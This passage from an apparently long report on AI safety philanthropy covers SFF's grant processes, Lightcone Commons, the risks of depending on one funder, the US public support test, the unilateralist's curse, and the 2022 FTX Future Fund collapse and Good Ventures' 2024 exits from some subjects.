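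Ben thinks the policy group is worthless, but he can't stop Ana from funding it. With only $200,000 to spend, they would take one turn each, and the lab and the policy group would get $100,000 each. A program that averaged their ratings would instead give the lab all $200,000, because the averages are 7.5 for the lab's first $100,000 and 5.5 for its second, but only 5 for the policy group's first.

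The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Recommenders who object can say so publicly. Two did so over a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, but the recommendation stood. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from a single track of three recommenders. SFF also runs a simulated recommender that averages the recommenders' evaluations, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the 2025 money.

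Tallinn influences nearly every stage of the process. He sets the priorities, helps choose the recommenders, decides how much to defer to each, and can adjust the final amounts. He can also fund projects that the process didn't endorse.

The split of money between evaluators can vary a lot, as it did in 2025. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a Freedom Track, concerned with AI and concentrated power, and a Fairness Track, concerned with using AI to help disadvantaged people. It expected each to recommend $2–4 million. SFF reports that the freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. Tallinn may have trusted the freedom recommenders more, or those recommenders may have found more projects they thought worth funding. Recommenders in both tracks also considered many projects outside their own track, so the totals are weak evidence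 of how much Tallinn cares about either subject.

Applicants can exploit this method by convincing recommenders that they could use more money. Suppose the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most a project can use. If recommenders believe that maximum is $200,000, the last few thousand dollars look almost worthless, and the project probably won't get the full amount. If they believe it is $400,000, the 200,000th dollar looks half as valuable as the first. A recommender from the 2021 round therefore advised applicants to ask for lots of money, provided they could explain how they would spend it.

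The precise curves can also make the opinions behind them look firmer than they are. A recommender in the 2024 and 2025 rounds writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

Applicants wait months for the outcome. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April. SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay the grants by the end of the year.

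Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses much the same method four times a year but is open to more donors. They can choose projects themselves, follow the platform's evaluators or bring their own evaluators. Donors share costs under rules set out in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026). If one donor wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. The first recommendations are due by 22 October 2026.

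A donor with strong political views can join the platform without controlling what anyone else supports. That could help controversial projects, which need support from only one donor or one evaluator whom a donor trusts.

### Small grants that one person can approve

For projects that can't wait several months, SFF gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets from which they can recommend grants on their own. Their combined budget was about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million when the programme began. A decision can come within a week, though SFF sets no deadline. If one speculator refuses a project, any of the others can still say yes.

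A Speculation Grant counts towards whatever the applicant later receives from the main round. If the recommenders in that round choose a smaller amount, the applicant keeps the difference. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, had already been awarded about $434,000 in Speculation Grants when the recommenders settled on $289,000.

Speculators' budgets grow or shrink with the quality of their choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving her with $150,000. Recommenders in the next main round judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use of money in that round. Tallinn decides how much to add to the speculators' budgets. In this example he adds three times the assessed value of all their grants, so Alice gets $99,000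 and now has $249,000. If he had added only the assessed value, she would have $183,000, less than she started with.

A speculator who wants a bigger budget should therefore support projects that the next recommenders will like. Tallinn helps choose both groups and sets the total for refills, so his preferences can influence even grants he has never looked at.

Manifund is an online regranting platform where projects post funding proposals publicly and chosen individuals have budgets to support them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes much smaller grants, mostly to its own students and course leaders. Its *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging roughly $650, most of which paid for computing power or access to AI models. A long investigation could easily cost more than a grant of that size.

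The Long-Term Future Fund has relied on a small group of fund managers to choose its grants. Its decisions depended on both the quality of the applications and how much money it expected to receive. During an earlier period of uncertainty, Bergal, then the fund's chair, reported that it had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its funding standard.

With full-time staff, the replacement fund should be able to investigate projects more thoroughly than the old one. In the meantime, the old fund is putting about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform. Lightcone Commons has also imported recent applications from the old fund and from Manifund so that more donors can see them.

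Applicants may meet the same people in several of these schemes. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, helped to design Speculation Grants, has a speculator's budget and has been a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit he leads. There are safeguards against favouritism. In the 2021 round, for example, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but couldn't direct money to it. But such rules don't make the evaluators' opinions independent of each other, so a project that Habryka thinks is a bad idea may have fewer separate chances of funding than there are schemes.

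## What dependence on one funder does to an organisation

A grant renewal that comes a month late may be enough to put an organisation with one main funder in trouble, long before it runs out of money. Dependence also affects what people propose, because they guess what the funder will like. In the US, a charity with one very large donor may lose its status as a public charity. Yet research on other non-profits gives only weak evidence that having more sources of money makes an organisation safer.

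### A grant from award to renewal

Lantern, an invented research group, has eight staff, costs of $150,000 a month and $450,000 in the bank. Its runway, the time it can operate on the money it already has, is three months. One funder then gives it $5.4 million over two years to double its staff. After six months of hiring, Lantern has 16 staff and spends $250,000 a month. The grant exactly covers its costs for the two years, so Lantern still has its $450,000 reserve when the grant ends, but that would now last less than two months.

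Lantern applies for a renewal at the end of month 18 and expects an answer within four months. It has $1.95 million left, enough for nearly eight months. But it has promised its staff three months' notice, so closing properly would require three months of full costs, or $750,000. Lantern will be down to that sum 4.8 months after applying. If the answer takes five months, the directors must either give notice without knowing the result or risk being unable to pay staff what they promised. Some staff will probably have taken other jobs by then, even if the funder always intended to renew the grant.

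Now suppose the funder refuses on time. Lantern has $950,000, and after setting aside the cost of closing, it has about 24 days to find another donor. Laying off half the staff at once would extend that to only about 40 days. Their notice would cost $300,000, and Lantern would have to set aside $450,000 for the remaining eight in case it closed later. That would leave $200,000 to run a group that costs $150,000 a month.

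Another funder probably couldn't rescue Lantern that quickly. A main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund would take far too long. One of the fund's speculators could decide within a week, but in early 2025 their budgets averaged only about $500,000 each, enough to cover two months of Lantern's costs.

A kinder funder would warn Lantern early or pay for an orderly closure. Many US employers could legally give less notice. But renewals do come late, as the queue for investigations at Coefficient Giving shows.

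Funders' refusals can also end programmes that other people think are worth keeping. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which introduces newcomers to safety research, warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that it might close. A former participant replied that its projects were probably weaker than those at MATS, because the people were more junior, but that it was good value for money. A funder could reasonably disagree, but with so few funders to ask, one or two refusals may be enough to close a programme.

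### Guessing what the funder wants

Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This can happen without any instruction from Coefficient Giving. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain power over an organisation when, like a dominant funder, they control something it badly needs, can decide who gets it, and face little competition in supplying it.

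Considering what the funder would think can help, since an experienced grantmaker may spot a weak plan. But people often act on a guess, and if they drop the plan, nobody finds out whether the guess was right. Even a correct guess can go out of date. A researcher who concluded in 2023 that Coefficient Giving had little interest in technical work may have abandoned a project it would have funded two years later. Coefficient Giving says that other funders can correct its blind spots, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent technical grants.

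Researchers argued in 2026 about whether funding discourages ambitious projects in particular. Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding both push people away from ambitious safety research, by which he meant work on fundamental problems that could greatly improve people's ability to control AI. His examples included agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. He praised those who had tried such work anyway.

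A commenter agreed about jobs, because AI companies steer their employees towards problems that matter to the companies now, but disagreed about funding. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker then said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical methods that aim at stronger safety guarantees. The grants went to people who wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, and he said they totalled more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends. He thought this limited how strong the bias could be, but didn't think it settled the argument.

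The figure shows that a researcher with an ambitious mathematical proposal has a real chance of funding, but it doesn't count researchers who never wrote a proposal because they expected a refusal. It also covers only one kind of ambitious work, and much of the money had been available for only a few months, so it is weak evidence about the incentives people faced when they chose their current projects.

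Braun later softened his claim. All the research directions he had named had some funding, and he thought Coefficient Giving was trying to support such work. He thought the main difficulty, which would arise in any field, was judging proposals that had no short-term milestones and often came from people without an obvious track record. He also thought a wider range of funders would help.

New funders might not help much if they ask the same people for advice. One commenter guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate these proposals, and that most of them have strong opinions and favourite projects. Others doubted that ambition should be encouraged. One thought it reasonable for ambitious work to face a higher bar, and another said that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting results they can't yet scale up.

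Braun estimated that one independent researcher he admired could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. A second or third philanthropic funder would do little to close a pay gap that large.

### The US public support test

Most US charities are presumed to be private foundations unless they show otherwise. An organisation funded by grants usually does this by passing the public support test. If it fails, it becomes a private foundation and faces stricter rules.

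Under the current rule, set out in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a US charity must get at least a third of its total support over the current year and the previous four from the public, governments or other public charities. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total, and spouses count as one donor. Public Counsel (2025), a public-interest law firm, explains that the 2% limit applies to private foundations as well as individuals and companies.

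Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years. One foundation gives $6 million, two others give $1 million each, and 100 small donors give $2 million between them. The limit is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. Each foundation's money counts toward public support only up to that limit, so the three together add $600,000. If every small donor gives less than $200,000, all $2 million counts. Public support is therefore $2.6 million, or 26%, which is below the one-third threshold.

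Small changes in who pays can matter more than the amount:

| Version of the example | Public support | Total support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.6 million | $10 million | 26% |
| The main foundation gives $2 million more | $2.72 million | $12 million | 23% |
| One of the $1 million grants comes from a publicly supported charity | $3.4 million | $10 million | 34% |
| The $6 million comes through a publicly supported charity's donor-advised fund | $8.4 million | $10 million | 84% |

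More money from the main foundation lowers the share of the charity's funding that counts as public support. To raise that share to a third with small gifts alone, the charity would need about $1 million more in such gifts. A charity with no small donors and no government money would need at least 17 large private donors, because 16 could supply at most 32%.

The last two rows depend on an exemption from the 2% limit for gifts from governments or from charities that are themselves publicly supported. A donor-advised fund legally belongs to the charity that runs it, so a donor's money can count in full if it passes through one. Leff (2026), in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right*, calls this an "egregious" loophole and wants the Treasury or Congress to close it. The Treasury proposed new rules on donor-advised funds in November 2023, mainly definitions and details of an excise tax,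 and the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* page still listed them as proposed in May 2026.

Several kinds of legal body pay the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Two organisations could depend equally on Coefficient Giving and get very different scores on the test because different bodies paid their grants. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence that an organisation is independent.

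A charity that fails the one-third test can still qualify with 10% if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. The IRS looks at whether it continually seeks money from the public or from government and other charities, whether its board represents the public, and whether it serves the public directly. The charity in the example, at 26%, could try this. A charity also keeps its status for the current year if it passed the one-third test the year before. One with income from its work, such as course fees, may instead pass another test, described in *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, that counts some of that income alongside gifts.

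Charities can also leave an "unusual grant" out of their public support calculation if it comes unexpectedly from a disinterested donor and is big enough to endanger the charity's status. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026) reports a June ruling that let one charity exclude a large foundation grant. This exclusion could help a group that receives a single windfall, but it would be hard to argue that a third renewal from the same funder was unexpected.

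New organisations don't have to pass the public support test in their first five tax years. One that became a charity in 2022 would first face it in 2027, so many young AI safety groups may not have been affected by it yet. Fast growth makes the test harder to pass. A charity that uses accrual accounting must count the present value of a multi-year grant when it receives the grant, which can lower its public support percentage for five years.

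### What happens to other non-profits

In 1991, Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed a widely used way to identify financially fragile charities. They called a charity vulnerable if a financial shock would probably make it cut its services straight away, and they looked for four warning signs in tax returns: little net wealth, few sources of revenue, thin margins and low administrative costs. They included low administrative costs because a charity with little administration has nothing to cut before its programmes. They classed a charity as at risk if it was in the worst fifth on any one measure, and as severely at risk if it was in the worst fifth on all four. This classification didn't by itself show that charities with few sources of revenue failed more often.

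Studies disagree on whether diversifying income protects an organisation. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) cites several that link diversification to lower vulnerability and steadier income, along with newer work that found harm. Chiako Hung and Mark Hager pooled about 40 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found a small positive association between diversification and financial health. Adding another kind of income is therefore unlikely to protect an organisation much by itself.

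Hager and Hung explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* how adding sources of income can help or hurt a nonprofit. A group that gets all its money from government contracts may collapse if it loses them, while one that gets only half its money that way has a chance of surviving. But a new source may also be less steady than the old one, much as an investment fund is riskier than a savings account. New sources also take time to find and manage, which is a burden for a group with ten staff.

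Results also seem to depend on the kind of organisation. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* followed 11,335 US emergency non-profits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification damaged their financial health. Its statistical method was meant to account for healthy organisations tending to stay healthy. Choi, in a dissertation on non-profits in recessions, found that some sources of income were much steadier than others and that diversification didn't protect every organisation.

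*How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, a 2007 article by William Foster and Gail Fine, found that of the more than 200,000 US non-profits opened since 1970, only 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of these had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as government, and had organised themselves around its needs. The study started from non-profits that had succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others followed the same strategy and failed.

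This finding is about relying on one type of funder, so it doesn't support depending on a single funder such as Coefficient Giving. A food bank that lives on corporate donations may have hundreds of companies to ask. Most of the research has a similar problem because it counts kinds of income, not individual funders. Researchers have sorted income into as few as three kinds or more than ten, and the choice can change the results. If foundation grants are one kind, a group with ten foundations behind it looks as concentrated as a group with one. The difference between having ten foundations and having one is probably what matters most for an AI safety organisation, and these studies provide little evidence about it.

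### Should the field have one dominant funder?

Lewars asks donors to compare one Coefficient Giving at twice its present size with two at its present size, and he prefers two. He acknowledges an interest in the answer, since he runs an advisory business and a small fund of his own.

His most immediate worry, which Lantern illustrates, is that a single grantmaker with incomplete information can practically decide whether an organisation survives. The best reply is that this grantmaker probably knows more about the organisation than a newcomer would. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her team invests heavily in expert grantmakers and trusts them because they are closest to the work. Expertise should make mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help a grantee that suffers from one and has no other funder to turn to.

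Lewars also thinks that people in separate organisations will catch each other's blind spots better than colleagues in one office. He concedes that new funders might hire people with the same views or poach staff from the existing one. But he thinks the pool of talent is wider than it looks, and points to the about 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This is a good answer for global health but less convincing for technical AI safety, if only a few dozen people can judge the hardest proposals.

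Dependence on one funder also means that a scandal or a collapse in its assets would hurt most of the field at once. Lewars points to the damage that FTX did in 2022, when it provided a much smaller share of the field's funding. An established funder with a large fortune is probably less likely to fail than a new one, but organisations could survive several small failures in different years more easily than one big failure.

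Lewars doubts that the same organisation can judge $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants equally well, because they call for different speeds and different amounts of checking. A large funder can set up separate teams, which cost less to run than separate foundations because they share lawyers and administrators. But small grants may still get little attention from people who each have tens of millions to give away. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* made this kind of argument for the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed early-stage researchers outside the big AI companies and some "weirder" projects. It estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work.

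Lewars compares the field to a market with only one buyer. The main funder's opinions determine which organisations anybody evaluates, and smaller donors usually follow. Tuna sees this reliance on another funder's judgement as a benefit, because many donors don't want to build their own foundation and repeat research that somebody else has done. Separate funders can also pay for the same work twice without realising it, which Lewars accepts has happened. Double funding seems easier to fix than a mistaken judgement that everyone has copied, because funders can tell each other what they plan to give, while nobody may notice the shared mistake.

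### The unilateralist's curse

Lewars worries most about the objection that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the action happens. With many independent funders, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them mistakes it for a good one.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each funder, judging independently, has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and a 60% chance of approving a good one.

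| Who must approve | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 99% |
| Any one of 15 funders | 79% | Almost 100% |
| At least two of five funders | 8% | 91% |

Going from one funder to five quadruples the chance that a harmful project gets money, but it also funds most of the good projects that a single funder would miss. If one proposal in ten is harmful, five funders do better overall unless the harm from a bad project is more than about 11 times the benefit from a good one. A harmful training course would probably do less damage than that, but research that makes AI systems more dangerous, or a campaign that turns a political party against AI safety, might do more.

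In the last row, where two of the five funders must agree, harmful projects are slightly less likely to be funded than under a single funder, and good ones are much more likely. But this result depends on the funders making independent judgments. Funders who share advisers and read the same forums will make many of the same mistakes, and the numbers will move back towards those in the first row.

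Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people share information and, in some cases, defer to the group. They did not recommend leaving the decision to one person. Lewars expects fewer than 15 funders of Coefficient Giving's size, and thinks a handful who share information would hardly be unilateralists. He adds that a lone funder has no equal who can talk it out of a mistake. That seems right, provided that funders do share information and that an enthusiastic funder listens when others object.

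### What a grantee can do

The simplest protection is a cap on one funder's share of income, which many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want, but it can be expensive. If the charity in the tax example refused to take more than half its money from one source, its main foundation could give only $4 million, the same amount as everyone else combined, and the charity's total income would drop from $10 million to $8 million. It would still fail the one-third test, with 31%.

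A cap on one funder's share of the budget makes more sense for policy groups, because their funding sources affect who will listen to them. Coefficient Giving says that a European policy group benefits from recognisably European funders, and a right-of-centre group from right-of-centre ones. A lab that studies neural networks benefits less from a balanced mix of donors, and might reasonably prefer to accept more money from one funder than a cap would allow.

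Matching grants encourage grantees to look for other funders. Coefficient Giving has occasionally promised a dollar for every dollar that a grantee raises elsewhere, which also gives other donors a reason to contribute. But half of the new money still comes from the main funder. Some of the other donors may have given because the main funder had approved the project, and they could leave when the main funder does.

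Reserves deal directly with Lantern's problem, but they are slow to build. If Lantern saved $300,000 a year, 10% of its annual budget, it would need five years to save six months' costs. Funders may also dislike giving money that will sit in a bank, especially if they expect AI to transform society within a few years. It would cost Lantern's funder much less to decide on renewals a year before each grant ended, which would leave Lantern enough time to look elsewhere if it was refused. Having two funders whose grants end in different years would give some of the same protection.

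Having several funders is the fullest remedy, and FAR.AI shows both why organisations want this and how hard the remedy is to check from outside. In 2023, someone at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, complained in a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter did credit the funder with being careful about the power this gave it. In January 2026, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had won more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and said a broader base of funders would help it stay independent and cope with changes in funding.

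FAR.AI named five principal supporters, without saying how much each gave: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. Rough notes in Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety* put Open Philanthropy's support for FAR.AI at about $25 million over two to three years. If all of that fell within the 2025 total, which it may not have, one funder supplied up to five-sixths of the money, and FAR.AI had the equivalent of about 1.4 equal-sized funders instead of five.

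FAR.AI's five supporters are not entirely separate, since Coefficient Giving has funded CSET, another of the five. FAR.AI is almost certainly safer than when it had fewer supporters, but how much safer depends on whether the other four could keep it running if Coefficient Giving left. We can't tell that from a list of their names.

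## Two funding shocks: FTX in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

AI safety organisations have twice lost support they were counting on from a large funder. In November 2022, less than nine months after it opened, the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the company that financed it, and many of its promised grants never arrived. In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several subjects, though it planned to give more overall. Politics played some part in this decision but none in the FTX collapse. The Good Ventures decision changed which kinds of AI safety work got money, while the total kept growing.

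### A fund that could spend $1 billion a year

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away his whole fortune. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that estimates of that fortune once exceeded $22 billion. Kahn puts Moskovitz's at $6.8 billion, so for a while Bankman-Fried looked likely to become the larger donor.

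The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. At launch, its team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and three of his colleagues also contributed. The fund supported work on AI safety, pandemics, economic growth, great-power relations and effective altruism.

The team wanted to find out which ways of giving could handle very large sums, so it tried several. In its regranting programme, more than 100 people chose grants from budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked these choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call for three weeks, received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69 of them, about 4%. Finally, staff made grants to projects they already knew about. By mid-June the fund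 had awarded the following amounts:

| Route | All grants | All money | AI grants | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The fund gave its totals as $132 million overall and $20 million for AI, which differ slightly from the sums of these rounded figures.

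AI therefore received about 15% of the money. Some of the $34 million for effective altruism groups probably helped bring people into AI safety, so a broader definition of AI safety funding would give a larger share. Nearly four in five AI grants came through regranting. These grants averaged about $180,000 and probably went mostly to individuals and small groups, which rarely have large reserves.

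The fund awarded $20 million in less than four months, a rate of at least $60 million a year. At that pace it would have been a major funder of AI safety, though much smaller than Coefficient Giving later became.

### Promises the fund couldn't keep

In early November 2022 FTX couldn't repay customers who wanted their money back. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune (2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

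The amount the fund still owed is uncertain. Kahn reports that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Another press report said that $90 million had gone through the fund. If that means actual payments, about $70 million was outstanding. One online commenter added about $30 million in regrants to the $160 million and guessed that $90 million never arrived. Another person suspected that the press had used an old total of the fund's promises, in which case the reported $90 million is weak evidence of what was paid.

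If AI's share of the unpaid money was also 15%, AI safety projects lost roughly $11–14 million in promised grants. The real loss may well have been smaller, because most of the fund's AI grants were small and it had less reason to split small grants into instalments. However, organisations had also begun to plan around a donor who might spend $1 billion a year, and this estimate excludes grants they expected but had not been promised.

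A missing instalment hurt grantees less if they had other funding. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities. It received the first part in February 2022, and the charity then put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica has many donors, and its managers told staff that they would use other resources to finish the work. A researcher living on one regrant usually can't do that. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, avoided the disruption because its trustees had turned down $7.5 million from the fund after checking where the money came from.

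### The risk of having to give money back

Even grantees who had received their money in full risked having to give it back. When a US company goes bankrupt, its estate, the legal body that gathers what is left for the creditors, can generally reclaim gifts from the previous two years if the company was already insolvent when it made them and got nothing of similar value in return. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong, and state law sometimes lets the estate reclaim older gifts.

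A group that may have to return its grant is worse off than one whose grant has simply ended. Suppose a small research group had received $600,000, half of a $1.2 million grant, and had $150,000 of it left in November 2022. It won't get the second half, and it may have to return the first, which is four times what it has left. The directors can't safely spend even the $150,000 until they know whether the FTX estate will ask for it back.

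The estate looked into at least one prominent AI safety organisation. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX told the bankruptcy court in Delaware that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and asked for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts. The motion did not seek repayment, but FTX described it as part of an investigation into money that left the company before the bankruptcy. The sum is about a third of what the Future Fund had awarded for AI by June, although FTX may have paid some of it later or through another body.

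Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in late 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million. Effective Ventures had received the same amount from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

### How recipients fared

Open Philanthropy invited grantees whose FTX money had not arrived to apply for its own grants. It also temporarily paused most new commitments on long-term risks and warned that it would have to raise its funding bar. Because more projects were now asking it for money, it had to refuse some that it would have accepted a month earlier, including some that had never dealt with FTX.

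The larger recipients seem to have survived. The Center for AI Safety was still winning grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, to which the Future Fund had awarded $15 million, mostly to pass on to others, grew quickly in the years after. But larger organisations are the easiest to trace, and the dozens of people and small projects that regrantors had supported could have given up or taken other jobs without outsiders noticing.

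Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had accepted Future Fund money although he distrusted Bankman-Fried. In the discussion under Beckstead and colleagues' letter, he explained that taking the money left other funders with more to spend on other projects, and that he expected it to come with more freedom. When Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, he encouraged the organisation to use a different lender because he didn't want a long relationship with FTX. The distinction was sensible, since a grant paid up front doesn't require the donor to stay solvent for years. But even an upfront grant was less safe than it looked, because the recipient might have to repay it.

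### Good Ventures narrows its scope

Berger announced Good Ventures' decision on 14 June 2024 in *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The exits made up less than 10% of any one focus area, and by default the foundation would enter no new causes in the near term. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI in 2024. If the 10% limit applied to that sum, the exits affected less than about $17 million a year of AI work.

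Good Ventures didn't list the subjects, and Berger named only one. Grantees' accounts and a later announcement suggest that the main ones were:

- **Digital minds.** This is research on whether AI systems could matter morally, for instance because they could suffer. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a possible new area, so Good Ventures was partly declining to enter the subject.
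- **Right-of-centre AI policy.** This covers groups that work on AI policy with US conservatives.
- **Rationalist projects.** The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Lightcone runs, and many AI safety researchers came through it.
- **Macrostrategy.** Researchers in this small field study which events and choices matter most for humanity's long-term future.
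- **Wild animals and invertebrates.** These grants, which included work on farmed shrimp and insects, had nothing to do with AI.

One person also mentioned gene editing but wasn't sure which uses were covered. The lack of an official list was a practical problem because other donors can't easily replace funding if they don't know which areas have lost it.

Good Ventures apologised for the effect on grantees and wrote that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. Berger apologised for the unpleasant surprise and for his organisation's failure to anticipate it better. He warned that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might need much of Good Ventures' attention. The decision could therefore discourage proposals on subjects well outside the list.

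### Too little attention or too much worry about reputation?

*An update from Good Ventures* gives limited attention as the main reason. The foundation had expanded quickly into many subjects without planning for the time and energy each would take from its leaders. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more strongly.

People who discussed the announcement found this incomplete. One asked why research on digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety grants, which were far larger. Moskovitz replied that he could put up with the stress of work he strongly believed in, but found it tiring to defend grants he had doubts about. He had thought about insect welfare, for example, for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to leave it to someone who was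 convinced.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for how grantees used his money. In 2019 the couple had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and the grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city blamed him anyway. A public explanation helped only a little. The experience also counted against a proposal to give an independent grantmaker a large endowment and let it make the awkward grants. Moskovitz had once suggested this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible.

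Habryka gave a less flattering account, arguing that Good Ventures had introduced something close to a blacklist, which ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions even when a project aimed to reduce AI risk. In a later podcast interview, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. As a result, he said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donors' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions and so would avoid anything doubtful.

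This is Habryka's side of the story, and he had reasons to be aggrieved, since his organisation had lost funding and he had come to believe that Open Philanthropy did more harm than good. The podcast's hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

Moskovitz accepted that reputation mattered but said repeatedly that it was only one of several concerns. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were scarcer for him than money. He seemed to confirm that odd-looking projects harmed the image of effective altruism, but later withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He also asked people to quote him rather than paraphrase him, which suggests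 he thought the discussion had gone badly.

On the public evidence, Good Ventures' decision to leave some subjects makes more sense as a judgement about which criticism was worth putting up with than as a simple wish to avoid bad press. Moskovitz was willing to take criticism for AI safety, but not for subjects he was unsure about or for people whose views he disliked. As one person pointed out, most hostile coverage of effective altruism had concerned FTX and fears about AI, and Good Ventures kept funding AI safety. The subjects it left had drawn much less criticism. Moskovitz replied that he expected plenty of criticism anyway, but that less exposure would still mean less of it.

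Habryka's claim about the effect on staff seems better supported. Berger pointed out that staff had never had complete freedom, because their grants had always gone through review. But when Habryka said that staff could no longer make a significant number of their best grants, Berger agreed that the number was "non-trivial", though he wouldn't call the change "huge". Moskovitz said that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to accept its choices by default. The following March, Berger acknowledged that the mix of grants Open Philanthropy recommended reflected its leaders' preferences less than before, because it was working for more donors with their own limits.

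### Did Good Ventures avoid the political right?

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund anyone even close to the right of centre in US politics. When someone replied "This is false", he complained that they had given no evidence. Others then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration. In 2021 it had also supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, which runs a well-known conservative conference.

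These grants disprove the claim that the organisation had never funded conservatives, but neither was for AI policy. Habryka asked an AI model to search the published 2024 grants for right-leaning recipients, and it found no clear examples. That is weak evidence, partly because he thought the model handled the AI grants poorly and partly because the database mostly left out money from other donors.

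The best evidence came more than a year later, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a "wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work. This wording implies that the foundation had previously been open to some such work but not all of it, which supports a milder version of what Habryka said.

### What grantees lost

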